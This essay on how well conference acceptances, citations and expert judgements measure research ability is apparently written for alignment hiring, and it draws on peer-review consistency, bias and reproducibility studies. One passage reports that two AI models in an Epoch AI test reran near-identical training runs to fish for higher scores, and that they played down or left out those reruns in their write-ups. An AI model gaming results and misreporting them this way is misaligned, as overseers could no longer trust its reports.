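Two committees that accepted papers at random, at the same acceptance rate *a*, would disagree on 2*a*(1 − *a*) of the papers, or 35 percent, and each would reject 77 percent of the papers the other accepted.

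| | 2014 | 2014, drawing lots | 2021 | 2021, drawing lots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers the committees disagreed about | 26% | 38% | 23% | 35% |
| Accepted papers the other committee rejected | 49% | 75% | 51% | 77% |
| Rejected papers the other committee accepted | 18% | 25% | 15% | 23% |

The real committees did about a third better than a lottery. The 2014 figure for accepted papers is imprecise because it rests on few acceptances. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that 38 to 62 percent of accepted papers could get in again.

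An acceptance is still evidence about a paper. In 2021, each committee accepted about 49 percent of the papers the other had accepted and 15 percent of those the other had rejected. But the correlation between the two committees' decisions was only about 0.35. By the attenuation formula given earlier, a single acceptance could correlate at no more than about 0.59 with later research quality, even if a paper's true merit captured that quality perfectly.

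Many of the disagreements were mild. The chairs showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what they thought of the difference. In 48 percent of the responses, the area chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45 percent, the area chair stood by their own committee, and in 7 percent, they thought the other committee was right. Counting near misses as agreement lowers the disagreement rate from 23 to 16 percent. In worse cases, one committee sometimes found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed, and for 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but they reached opposite decisions.

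The 2021 results give little support for relying on spotlights and orals to avoid the problem. One committee chose 29 papers for these honours and the other chose 25, with only three in common. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues point out in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, a shorter account of the same results, that more than half of the spotlights picked by either committee were rejected outright by the other. The full table of outcomes implies that the other committee accepted 52 percent of spotlights and orals in some form, against 49 percent of ordinary posters. With only 54 such honours in the sample, a moderate real difference could have gone undetected, but a spotlight clearly does not guarantee that other reviewers would have liked the paper.

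The design had one weakness because some authors focused on whichever copy had the better reviews, and for 50 papers they commented only on that copy. This could have caused disagreements that weren't due to the reviewers, although only two of those 50 papers were accepted.

Cortes and Lawrence also looked at where the inconsistency came from. They treated each review score as the sum of the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed leniency, shared quality had a variance of 1.28 and personal opinion 1.27, so about half of the remaining variation in scores was opinion that other reviewers didn't share. Some of that may be carelessness, but reviewers also have different expertise and care about different things.

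### Whether acceptance has become more random

NeurIPS committees were about as consistent in 2021 as in 2014, even though the conference received more than five times as many submissions. The evidence for later years is only indirect. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) uses public ICLR data to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed in each year from 2017 to 2025. Huang separates paper quality from reviewer noise using the spread of scores within each paper, then simulates two sets of reviewers for every paper and converts their scores into decisions with a rule fitted to the real decisions. The simulated committees disagree on 20 to 25 percent of papers.

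Huang finds no robust trend in disagreement. It rises by 0.25 percentage points a year when the simulation uses each year's actual number of reviewers, indistinguishable from no change. With the number fixed at two, it rises by 0.62 points a year, but about two-thirds of that rise comes from authors withdrawing more papers. Withdrawn papers rose from none of the 2017 data to a quarter of the 2025 data. They were mostly weak papers that any two committees would have rejected, so leaving them out makes the remaining decisions look harder.

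*An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) found that the share of accepted ICLR papers that would be accepted again in simulations fell from 75 percent in 2017 to 66 percent in 2020. Huang's longer series helps explain why the two findings differ, because 2020 and 2021 were the two least stable years for accepted papers and stability improved in 2022. Tran and colleagues also found that going from two reviewers to five would raise consistency by only 3 points, because area chairs differ in what they are willing to accept.

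Huang's method underestimated disagreement when tested against the 2021 experiment. Leaving out withdrawn papers, it predicted 21.9 percent disagreement with four reviewers per paper, while the real committees disagreed on about 26.6 percent. One likely reason is that the public scores date from after the reviewers' discussion, so they hide disagreements that the discussion resolved. The simulation also leaves out any randomness in the area chair's decision, and adding it raises the prediction to 25.7 percent. Huang wrote the analysis plan after fitting the models, so the results are exploratory. The estimate is good enough to show that chance plays a large part in ICLR's decisions, but not to detect a small change over time. It gives someone reading a CV no good reason to treat a 2025 ICLR acceptance as much luckier than one from 2018.

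### What review scores predict

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence used citations to check whether the committees had chosen the right papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

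Part of that contrast comes from restriction of range, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores. If scores predicted citations equally well at every level and the conference simply accepted the top quarter by score, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would imply one of about 0.15 among the accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is only about two standard errors lower, so the evidence that reviewers are especially bad at ranking good papers is suggestive at best.

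Tran and colleagues found a similar pattern at ICLR 2020, where the correlation was 0.46 across all submissions but 0.17 among accepted posters and 0.22 among rejected papers. They attributed most of the difference to exposure, because acceptance itself brings a paper more readers. Restriction of range again explains some of it. Under the same assumptions, it would reduce an overall correlation of 0.46 to about 0.25 among accepted papers and 0.35 among rejected ones. The observed correlations are lower still, so exposure probably matters too.

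Reviewers' other answers in 2014 predicted citations slightly better. Their answers to a separate question about whether a paper might have a major impact correlated with citations at 0.16, and their confidence in their own reviews correlated at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that confidence reflects how clearly the paper was written. An evaluator who looks up the review scores of an applicant's accepted papers will learn very little about which papers other researchers went on to use.

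Authors may know more than reviewers about which of their papers will be cited most. Su and colleagues studied how authors ranked their own papers at ICML 2023. Among accepted papers, each author's top-ranked paper averaged 27.4 citations and the lowest-ranked averaged 13.8. When they grouped the same authors' papers by final review score, the highest-scored averaged 25.6 citations and the lowest-scored 17.6, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were ranked first by at least one of their authors.

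Among accepted papers, much of the authors' advantage over the reviewers comes from the one paper with 979 citations. Its authors had ranked it first, although it had the lowest review score of their submissions. The comparison covers 280 authors, so counting this paper once adds about 3.5 citations to its group's average. Without it, the averages would be roughly 24 and 14 by the authors' ranking, and 26 and 14 by review score. The upper quartiles are the same under both methods, at 21 and 15 citations.

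The result for rejected papers is more reliable because no single paper affects it nearly as much. Papers ranked first averaged 12.4 citations and those ranked last averaged 6.4, while papers with high review scores averaged 10.0 and those with low scores averaged 9.2. Excluding self-citations did not change the pattern.

A publication record therefore leaves out information that the author has, especially about work that reviewers rejected. An interviewer who asks applicants to pick their best paper should let them choose from rejected and unpublished work too. ICML has started to use such information by including authors' rankings of their own submissions in its 2026 decisions.

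Authors often misjudge their own papers, though. In a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues ran alongside the 2021 experiment, the typical author gave a paper a 70 percent chance of acceptance, when the real rate was about 26 percent. About a third of the time, co-authors disagreed about which of their joint papers was better. An applicant's ranking of their own papers is useful, but their opinion of how good the papers are in absolute terms is much less useful.

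### Resubmission and repeated success

Authors can also resubmit a rejected paper to another conference. Suppose a paper has a 25 percent chance of acceptance at each main conference, and its authors send it to NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML in turn until one accepts it. The chance that all three reject it is 0.75³ ≈ 0.42, so it has a 58 percent chance of ending up on their publication record.

| Chance of acceptance per round | After one round | After three rounds |
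|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% |
| 25% | 25% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% |

A weak paper submitted three times is slightly more likely to appear on a publication record than an average paper submitted once. Resubmitting takes time, so the record also favours people who can wait. Someone living on a six-month grant may have to move on when a doctoral student with two years of funding left could revise and resubmit.

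The calculation assumes that the chance of acceptance stays the same in every round. Across a real set of submissions, the chance falls with each round because the remaining papers are weaker on average. In the 2021 experiment, 34 percent of papers were accepted by at least one of the two committees. If the committees' decisions had been unrelated, the figure would have been 40 percent.

Tran and colleagues found that papers online for more than three months before the ICLR deadline did better than newer ones in every year from 2017 to 2020. Many of the older papers had probably been rejected by an earlier conference. Researchers may have improved them before resubmitting, or they may have resubmitted only their better rejected papers.

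Older data suggest that resubmission used to add fewer papers to main-conference records than the arithmetic implies. Cortes and Lawrence found that 427 of the 1,264 papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 were later published, but only 61 of those were at ICML, ICLR or NeurIPS. They searched by title and author, so they will have missed papers whose titles changed a lot.

Several acceptances can be stronger evidence of ability than one. If each paper by a strong researcher has a 40 percent chance of acceptance and each paper by an ordinary researcher has a 20 percent chance, the strong researcher is twice as likely to get a single submission accepted, but 2⁴ = 16 times as likely to get four out of four accepted.

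But a publication record lists only the accepted papers. Each rejection is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 times as likely for the strong researcher as for the ordinary one, so if the researcher had six rejections as well as the four acceptances, the ratio falls from 16 to about 2.8. With sixteen rejections, the evidence favours the ordinary researcher by about 6 to 1. An evaluator could therefore learn as much from asking how many papers the researcher submitted as from the list of acceptances.

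Cortes and Lawrence warn against using counts of papers at top conferences to judge individual researchers. They worry most about early-career researchers and company performance reviews that cover a short period, because a few lucky or unlucky decisions can dominate a short record. Alignment teams often hire people early in their careers. A second paper should therefore change a team's opinion of a candidate more than a tenth would, but luck may still explain much of a two-paper record.

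Looking at several papers averages out only the luck that differs between them. If an applicant wrote all four papers with the same famous supervisor on the same fashionable topic, every paper had those advantages.

### What a famous name adds

The best-known experiment on prestige in computer science comes from WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, 2017) assigned four reviewers to each of 500 papers, though a few papers received only three reviews. Two reviewers could see the authors' names and institutions (single-blind review), and the other two could not (double-blind review).

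The reviewers who saw names were more likely to give positive reviews to papers from well-known authors and institutions. Seeing a famous author multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63, a top university by 1.58, and a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook) by 2.10. If a paper had a 25 percent chance of a positive review from a reviewer who couldn't see names, seeing a top company would raise that chance to 41 percent, and seeing a top university would raise it to about 35 percent.

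These figures probably overstate the bias somewhat. Tomkins and colleagues controlled for quality using the scores of the two reviewers who couldn't see names, but such scores correlated at only 0.38 between reviewers. If papers from top companies really are better on average, this rough control will miss some of the difference, which will then look like an effect of the name. Reviewers also chose which papers they wanted to review, and those who saw names leaned towards papers from top institutions. The experiment stopped before the discussion stage, so it doesn't show how many final decisions would have changed.

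The main conferences now hide authors' names from reviewers. ICLR made the switch in 2018, and *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2021) compared the years before and after. Scores fell for the third of papers whose authors had the most citations, and did not change significantly for the rest. Acceptance decisions barely changed, probably because many of the affected papers were above the threshold anyway. But *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (2022) cites a study outside ICLR in which encouraging authors to anonymise their papers raised acceptance by 5.6 percent for low-prestige authors.

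Hiding names works only if reviewers and area chairs don't already know who wrote the paper. Authors may post a preprint (a public version with their names on it) while the conference reviews the anonymous one. In Su and colleagues' ICML sample, more than half of the papers were online before authors received their reviews.

Tran and colleagues found that area chairs at ICLR 2020 favoured papers from the ten top-ranked universities by the equivalent of 0.15 points of average review score. Three universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell) accounted for most of this advantage, and the advantage of a visible preprint was significant only for their papers, at 0.67 points. Google's papers had no advantage and Microsoft's had a penalty of 0.50 points, which is hard to explain as deference to prestige, so it would be unwise to read much into the results for individual institutions.

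*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026), a much larger study, found a similar pattern with smaller numbers. It covered 10,416 ICLR papers from 2019 to 2025 whose scores were close to the acceptance threshold, where the area chair has the most discretion. At equal scores, papers with no author from a top-25 institution had an acceptance rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower. The gap was 3.4 points when a preprint had revealed the authors and 0.2 points when none had. The overall gap for 2019 to 2025 did not pass the study's strictest statistical test, but the 2.8-point gap at ICLR 2026 did.

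Ibrahim and colleagues then tested whether area chairs held outsiders to a higher standard. If so, the outsiders' accepted papers should be better than insiders' papers with the same scores. They found no sign of this, and the outsiders' papers received fewer citations. This doesn't rule out a higher standard, because famous institutions may attract citations for the same reasons that they attract acceptances. The preprint result isn't conclusive either, since authors choose whether to post a preprint, and those who do may differ in other ways.

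For someone reading a CV, the size of the effect matters more than its cause. At 3.4 percentage points per paper, an author from a top institution with four borderline papers and four preprints could expect about 0.14 more acceptances than an outsider with the same scores. Chance matters far more, since a second NeurIPS committee would reject half of the papers the first accepted. These studies therefore give little support to the idea that strong records mostly reflect reviewers' deference to famous names.

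These experiments don't rule out a larger role for prestige before review. If a famous laboratory's help makes a student's paper better, hiding the names from reviewers doesn't remove that advantage. None of the studies randomly assigned students to laboratories, so they can't separate the student's contribution from the laboratory's.

A paper's topic can also give it an advantage that anonymous review doesn't remove. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026), Xu, Dai and colleagues examined 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. Acceptance rates ranged from 18 percent for papers on recognition to 46 percent for papers on radiance fields, a way of reconstructing three-dimensional scenes. Topic helped predict acceptance even among papers with the same review score. Among 2026 papers that scored about 5, the acceptance rate for a topic near the top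 of the range was 15 percentage points higher than for one near the bottom. Small samples produce part of that spread. If a topic has 50 papers and a true acceptance rate of 30 percent, its observed rate will typically be off by about 6 points.

A topic's popularity may affect whether a paper is accepted. In 2025 ICLR accepted 56 percent of papers on test-time scaling (giving a model more computation when it answers) and 21 percent of papers on convolutional networks, an older design for processing images. The newer topic may also have attracted better papers. Either way, two equally skilled applicants could have quite different records because one joined a popular area early. Choosing such an area might show good judgement about where machine learning is going, or the applicant might just have followed their supervisor's topic.

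### Citations as a measure of alignment value

The studies that compare decisions with later outcomes rely mainly on citations, which measure uptake, not value to alignment. The refusal test described earlier, which models pass by refusing anything that contains the word "bomb", could collect hundreds of citations if every later paper reported a score on it. A careful demonstration that one company's training method leaves hidden behaviour in place might persuade that company to drop the method but be cited only five times. Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge that citation counts miss adoption in industry and public policy.

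The lack of correlation between scores and citations is therefore weaker evidence against reviewers than it seems, because they may be judging soundness reasonably well while other researchers cite whatever is popular. Similarly, the authors in Su and colleagues' study may have been good at predicting popularity rather than value.

The two-committee experiments don't depend on citations. If two committees each reject half of the papers the other accepts, they can't both be measuring the same quality accurately, whether it is popularity or usefulness to alignment. Greater consistency wouldn't show that they were measuring usefulness, because, as Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly. To find out whether conferences favour useful alignment work, alignment researchers would have to rate accepted and rejected papers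 without knowing which were which, and their ratings would help only if they agreed with one another reasonably well.

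## What papers show about engineering and experimental skill

Publication records may be weaker evidence of experimental skill than they seem, whatever they show about judgement. Reviewers see only the finished paper, while a team hiring an experimenter cares mostly about the work behind it.

### What a reviewer can see

Suppose an alignment team wants to know whether a language model cheats more on programming tasks when nobody appears to be checking. The team has to write the training and evaluation code, choose a baseline, and find the bugs. If the model cheats on 14 percent of tasks in one condition and 10 percent in the other, they have to work out whether the difference is real and what caused it, and then write up the results. A reviewer can judge some of these skills well from a paper but can learn almost nothing about others.

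| Skill | What a reviewer can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Writing training and evaluation code | That some code ran and produced numbers | Whether the code does what the text describes |
| Choosing baselines | Which baselines the authors reported | How hard they tried to make the baselines work |
| Finding bugs | Almost nothing | The bugs they fixed and the ones they missed |
| Reading ambiguous results | Whether the conclusions follow from the reported numbers | Results the authors left out |
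| Writing up | Nearly everything | Who wrote it |

Reviewers could learn more from the code, but they may not have it. Under the NeurIPS checklist, reprinted in *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), authors are expected to provide some reasonable way to reproduce their results but don't have to release code. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) argues that conference review is in any case too short for reviewers to repeat experiments or analyse them thoroughly.

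Baseline comparisons are easy to get wrong, because a new method looks better when its authors put little effort into the old one. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) cites a study of neural recommenders, systems that suggest products or films. The 12 methods reproduced in the study had all passed peer review at prestigious conferences between 2015 and 2018, but 11 of them did worse than simple baselines. This is a small sample from one subfield.

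Ethan Perez's weights for the skills of collaborators on alignment experiments widen the apparent gap between what papers show and what the work requires. Perez gives 45 percent to speed of implementation, which a single paper doesn't show at all, and 5 percent to clear communication, which it shows best.

### Whether published results hold up

If a paper's acceptance is good evidence of careful work, others should usually be able to reproduce its results. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to implement 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 without looking at the authors' code. A paper passed if Raff's own code confirmed at least 75 percent of its claims, with some leeway on the numbers, such as accepting a 300-fold speed-up where the paper claimed 700-fold. Of the 255 papers, 162 (63.5 percent) passed.

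Raff then tested which of 26 features were associated with success. Readability had the strongest association. Raff measured it by how many times he had to read a paper to get a nearly complete implementation. The association may be partly circular, since anyone who can't get a method to work will read the paper again. Neither publication venue (p = 0.342) nor number of authors (p = 0.497) had a statistically significant association with success. So the study provides no evidence that papers from famous conferences were better executed than others, though 255 papers are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Raff also picked papers out of personal interest, and some failures may have been his fault rather than the paper's.

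Having the authors' code helps people reproduce a paper's results less than one might expect. *CORE-Bench* (2024) looked at 28 attempts from a 2022 reproducibility challenge in which both code and data were available, and 10 succeeded only in part.

Much of the newer work uses AI agents, which are language models that can run code and work through a long task by themselves. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) asked four agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. When a paper's authors had released their code, data and trained model, the best agent reproduced 41 percent of the results. The best rate was 27 percent when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15 percent when it also had to write the code.

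Those low rates are probably due more to the agents than to the papers. Failed attempts used only 29 percent of their computing budget on average, and the most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) reports a similar problem from an audit at a real conference. The agent's runs failed for 85 of 133 results, but it judged that 68 of those failures needed no action from the authors. Three of the 48 successful runs did need action, because their outputs were incomplete or didn't match the paper.

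*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) describes the largest reproduction effort so far, a 19-day challenge in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from ICML 2026. An automated judge assessed the logs. Participants confirmed at least one claim in 51 percent of the papers and fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12 percent. They falsified or contested at least one claim in 23 percent.

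The last figure may partly reflect false alarms, because the organisers had extracted about 16 claims per paper. If participants tested all of them and wrongly reported 1.6 percent as false, then 1 − 0.984¹⁶ ≈ 23 percent of flawless papers would end up in that group. Salunkhe and colleagues note that the organisers re-checked every claimed falsification, so the real rate of false alarms was probably lower. Some attempts were also too weak to find anything. For example, JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tried to reproduce a paper about where honesty emerges during a model's training by running five mathematics problems on Claude Haiku 4.5.

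None of these studies gives a reliable rate of serious errors in accepted papers. Raff's figure and the 2022 challenge suggest that roughly a third of papers contain an important claim that a competent outsider can't fully confirm. An evaluator hiring for experimental skill should therefore examine a paper's code rather than rely on its acceptance. This is usually possible, since about three-quarters of the 687 NeurIPS 2025 papers that Salunkhe and colleagues classified had released their code.

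A code repository can also show how someone handles bugs. *ReproRepo* (2026) collected 7,553 reproducibility problems that users had found in 1,149 conference papers and reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Popular code attracts more complaints, so the number of complaints is weak evidence of an author's skill. But an author who finds and fixes the cause of a complaint has shown a debugging skill that can't be seen in the paper. NeurIPS now also invites papers that reproduce published claims, and an applicant who has written one has shown that they can check someone else's experiment.

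### Who did the work

Most papers have several authors, and outsiders can rarely tell from the author list who did what. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 authors. The first page marks two of them as equal contributors and five as the core team. The paper later shows that three others belonged to the research groups whose unpublished questions the study used, and that twelve collaborators filled in a survey of predictions before seeing any results. An evaluator still wouldn't know which of the 24 built the software or had the idea.

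Suppose an applicant is a middle author on four papers, each with six authors, two of whom did the engineering. If the engineers were a new random pair each time, the applicant would have an 80 percent chance of having done the engineering on at least one paper (1 − (2/3)⁴) and about a 1 percent chance of having done it on all four. If the same two people did it every time, both chances would be one in three. Real groups are somewhere in between, so an applicant with four middle authorships could have a lot of engineering experience or none.

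Code repositories record who submitted each line, but this has become less useful lately because that person may not have written it. An interviewer can also ask an applicant to describe the worst bug in a project and how they found it, which is hard to answer well for someone who didn't work on the project.

### Papers and AI agents

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that the vast majority of people he meets at leading AI companies now code entirely through AI systems. This changes how strongly a finished paper indicates that its author is a good engineer. As an invented example, suppose that a strong engineer used to have a 60 percent chance of turning a decent idea into a publishable experiment, and a weak engineer had a 15 percent chance. A finished paper then favoured the strong engineer by 4 to 1. If agents raise those chances to 80 and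 60 percent, the same paper favours the strong engineer by only 1.33 to 1. Four successes out of four used to favour the strong engineer by 256 to 1, but now favour them by about 3 to 1. With other percentages, the ratio would still shrink if agents helped weak engineers more than strong ones.

Kirgis and colleagues tested how much of the engineering agents can do. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data meets data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and its own computing power for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

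The agents handled the engineering, getting crashing machines working again and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question about this had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. People patched one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. The graders still clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

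The graders found the agents' opening ideas reasonable and close to their own first approaches, and the problems came later. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent dismissed six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly on weak evidence, and then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of that kind could work. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.

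Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the study's core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so a single model or set of tools is less likely to be the cause.

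*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that uses a more objective measure. Two models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each of the two models had 3,000 hours of GPU time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous count, and 15 percent after adjusting for how much its method slowed down training. The method from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 didn't improve performance.

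Both models then made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would produce a higher score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A reviewer who saw only the write-ups would probably have missed this, and a human author who had delegated the work might have too.

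AI-written papers have passed peer review. Kirgis and colleagues describe two cases from 2025. The AI Scientist-v2 system entered three manuscripts in an ICLR workshop, where standards are lower than at the main conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's makers withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted to the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing, though people helped prepare the manuscript and reply to reviewers. Neither case shows how often such papers are accepted, because a developer can submit many and mention only the ones that get in.

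Some AI-written papers only appear sound. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a test of 45 manuscripts from six automated research systems. An automated reviewer accepted 10 of them, and 59 percent of the human reviews of those 10 identified fabricated or unsupported claims.

The number of papers is also growing quickly. arXiv, the server where most machine learning researchers post preprints, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. On 1 October it limited each submitter to two submissions a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce papers, which AI has put in doubt. The cap is a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. It won't make long lists of preprints rare, because it applies only to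 the person who submits, and co-authors can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out.

### Whether engineering skill still matters

This could mean that papers have become worse evidence of engineering skill, which employers could address by testing that skill directly. It could also mean that engineering skill itself matters less, in which case employers should want to hire people more for their judgement and less for their ability to write code.

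The evidence for the first reading is fairly strong. That reading requires only that agents can do much of the engineering behind a typical paper, and Kirgis and colleagues saw them do this on two real research questions. The reading applies mainly to recent papers.

The second reading also has some support. Salunkhe and colleagues note that, by the companies' own accounts, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI increasingly let agents run experiments but still decide for themselves which results to trust. In a critique of arXiv's cap, Avasthi (2026) similarly argues that research done with AI is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results.

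But engineering remains harder than this suggests. Newer models tested by Epoch AI still failed to match the human training method, even though they had apparently memorised it, and Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck. Salunkhe and colleagues' best agent failed on most papers even when it had the code, data and trained model, though stronger models might do better. It is also uncertain whether judgement will stay with people. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic says that humans now make only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in its research. This is the company's own account, and the few decisions left to people may be the most important ones.

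Even if judgement becomes the scarcer skill, publication records won't necessarily start to measure it. In the illustrative model, execution skill has a weight of 0.6 in the record. Suppose agents reduce that weight to 0.2 and nothing else changes. The variance of records falls from 1 to 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.44 = 0.68, and each trait's correlation with the record becomes its weight divided by √0.68.

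| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the record with execution skill | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Correlation of the record with problem choice | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Correlation of the record with prestige | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Share of the record's variance due to noise | 44% | 65% |

Papers lose most of their value as evidence of execution and become only slightly better evidence of problem choice. Prestige and luck mostly replace execution in determining which papers succeed. Reviewers could change this by giving more weight to whether a question was worth asking, but they would have to agree on which questions are.

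Of the execution skills, agents seem worst at noticing that a result is wrong or doesn't support the conclusion. The philosophy graduate whose ordinary prompts were three times as long as her test-like ones could now have an agent build and run her experiment, but she would still have to notice the difference in length. A team could test for this by giving applicants an agent's code, logs and write-up with a few planted faults, such as a neglected baseline or a score picked from repeated runs, and seeing which faults they find in an afternoon.

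## Tests of how well researchers judge proposals

An accepted paper is an indirect sign that its author chooses good problems. A more direct test is to show researchers some proposals, ask which is best, and compare their answers with one another's or with the results when someone carried out the proposals. Several groups have run such tests since 2024. Most wanted to know whether AI models can judge research, and compared the models with people.

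### Ten safety researchers and 135 proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) report the test closest to alignment hiring. They recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for four-month experimental projects, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers scored each set of three proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements, and revised their scores.

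Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher. Random choices would agree half the time.

| Preferences checked | Number (without ties) | Agreement | Clearly above chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 370 (328) | 53% | No |
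| Strongly confident, before discussion | 76 (70) | 59% | No |
| All, after discussion | 353 (285) | 49% | No |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 65 (58) | 68% | Yes |
| Filtered set | 92 (85) | 77% | Yes |

The margin of error on the 53 percent is at least 5 points, so the result could easily be chance. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which was 49 percent across all the revised scores. Agreement was clearly higher only for the strongly confident preferences after discussion, with a margin of error of about 12 points on 58 comparisons. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58, but agreement was at least as high for the other researchers' 28, at 75 percent.

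The 77 percent comes from a much easier task. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if a researcher who was strongly confident after discussion had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Four researchers comparing three proposals on each of 45 questions could express up to 540 preferences, and only 19 passed this filter. Most of the 92 final pairs therefore combine proposals written for different questions. Often no second researcher had scored both, so the team compared scores from two different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent.

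Experts usually agree when one of them sees a large difference and is sure of it. A funder choosing between two decent proposals should expect experts to agree at a rate much closer to 53 percent.

### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement can be turned into an estimate of accuracy under two assumptions: each pair has one right answer, and each researcher independently finds it with probability *p*. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement *a* is

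*a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

and therefore

*p* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 53 percent implies that each researcher is right about 62 percent of the time. Agreement of 68 percent implies 80 percent accuracy, and 77 percent implies 87 percent. The margin of error matters a lot at the low end, where 53 percent agreement is compatible with any accuracy from 50 to about 70 percent.

Both assumptions are doubtful. Some pairs may have no right answer. Baig and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons for 129 disagreements, and it attributed 21 percent to differences in how much weight people gave to importance, tractability and novelty. It attributed another 23 percent to different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. Those disagreements have a right answer, but nobody knew it yet. About 17 percent arose because someone had misread the proposal,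 which more careful reading would fix.

Researchers may also agree because they make the same mistake, such as overrating the same technique, and the formula doesn't account for this. Agreement alone also doesn't show whether judges are good or bad, because under the formula an accuracy of 38 percent produces the same 53 percent agreement as an accuracy of 62 percent.

Differences in difficulty between pairs cause a further problem. Suppose the answer is obvious to everyone for 6 percent of pairs and everyone guesses on the rest. Agreement is then 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.5 = 53 percent, but average accuracy is also 53 percent, not 62. The TASTE results suggest that difficulty varied. On pairs that one researcher felt strongly about, the others agreed with that researcher 68 percent of the time. If the others had been right on only 62 percent of those pairs, even a perfect judge would have matched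 them 62 percent of the time. The gap is within the margin of error, but the most likely explanation is that those pairs were easier for everybody.

### What low agreement means for credentials

Suppose a funder wants to know whether people with strong publication records choose better problems, and scores them by how often they match an expert's preferences between pairs of proposals. If the expert is right 62 percent of the time, someone with perfect judgement will match on 62 percent of pairs, and someone flipping a coin will match on 50 percent. Two applicants who are right 70 and 60 percent of the time will match on about 55 and 52 percent. The funder would need about 6,500 pairs from each applicant to have an 80 percent chance of telling them apart at the 5 percent significance level.

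When experts barely agree on which proposal is better, their opinions can't show that a credential strongly predicts good choices, whether that credential is a paper, a doctorate or a reference. Papers could still be informative, since a real difference in judgement could exist without showing up in those opinions. But a research lead who is sure that people with NeurIPS papers have better taste in alignment problems is probably using their own taste as the standard, and another lead might well disagree.

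The results for the ten researchers in TASTE show how hard it is to identify a good judge. Before discussion, their individual rates of agreement ranged from 45 to 61 percent. Each made between 12 and 53 comparisons, so chance alone would produce at least that much spread.

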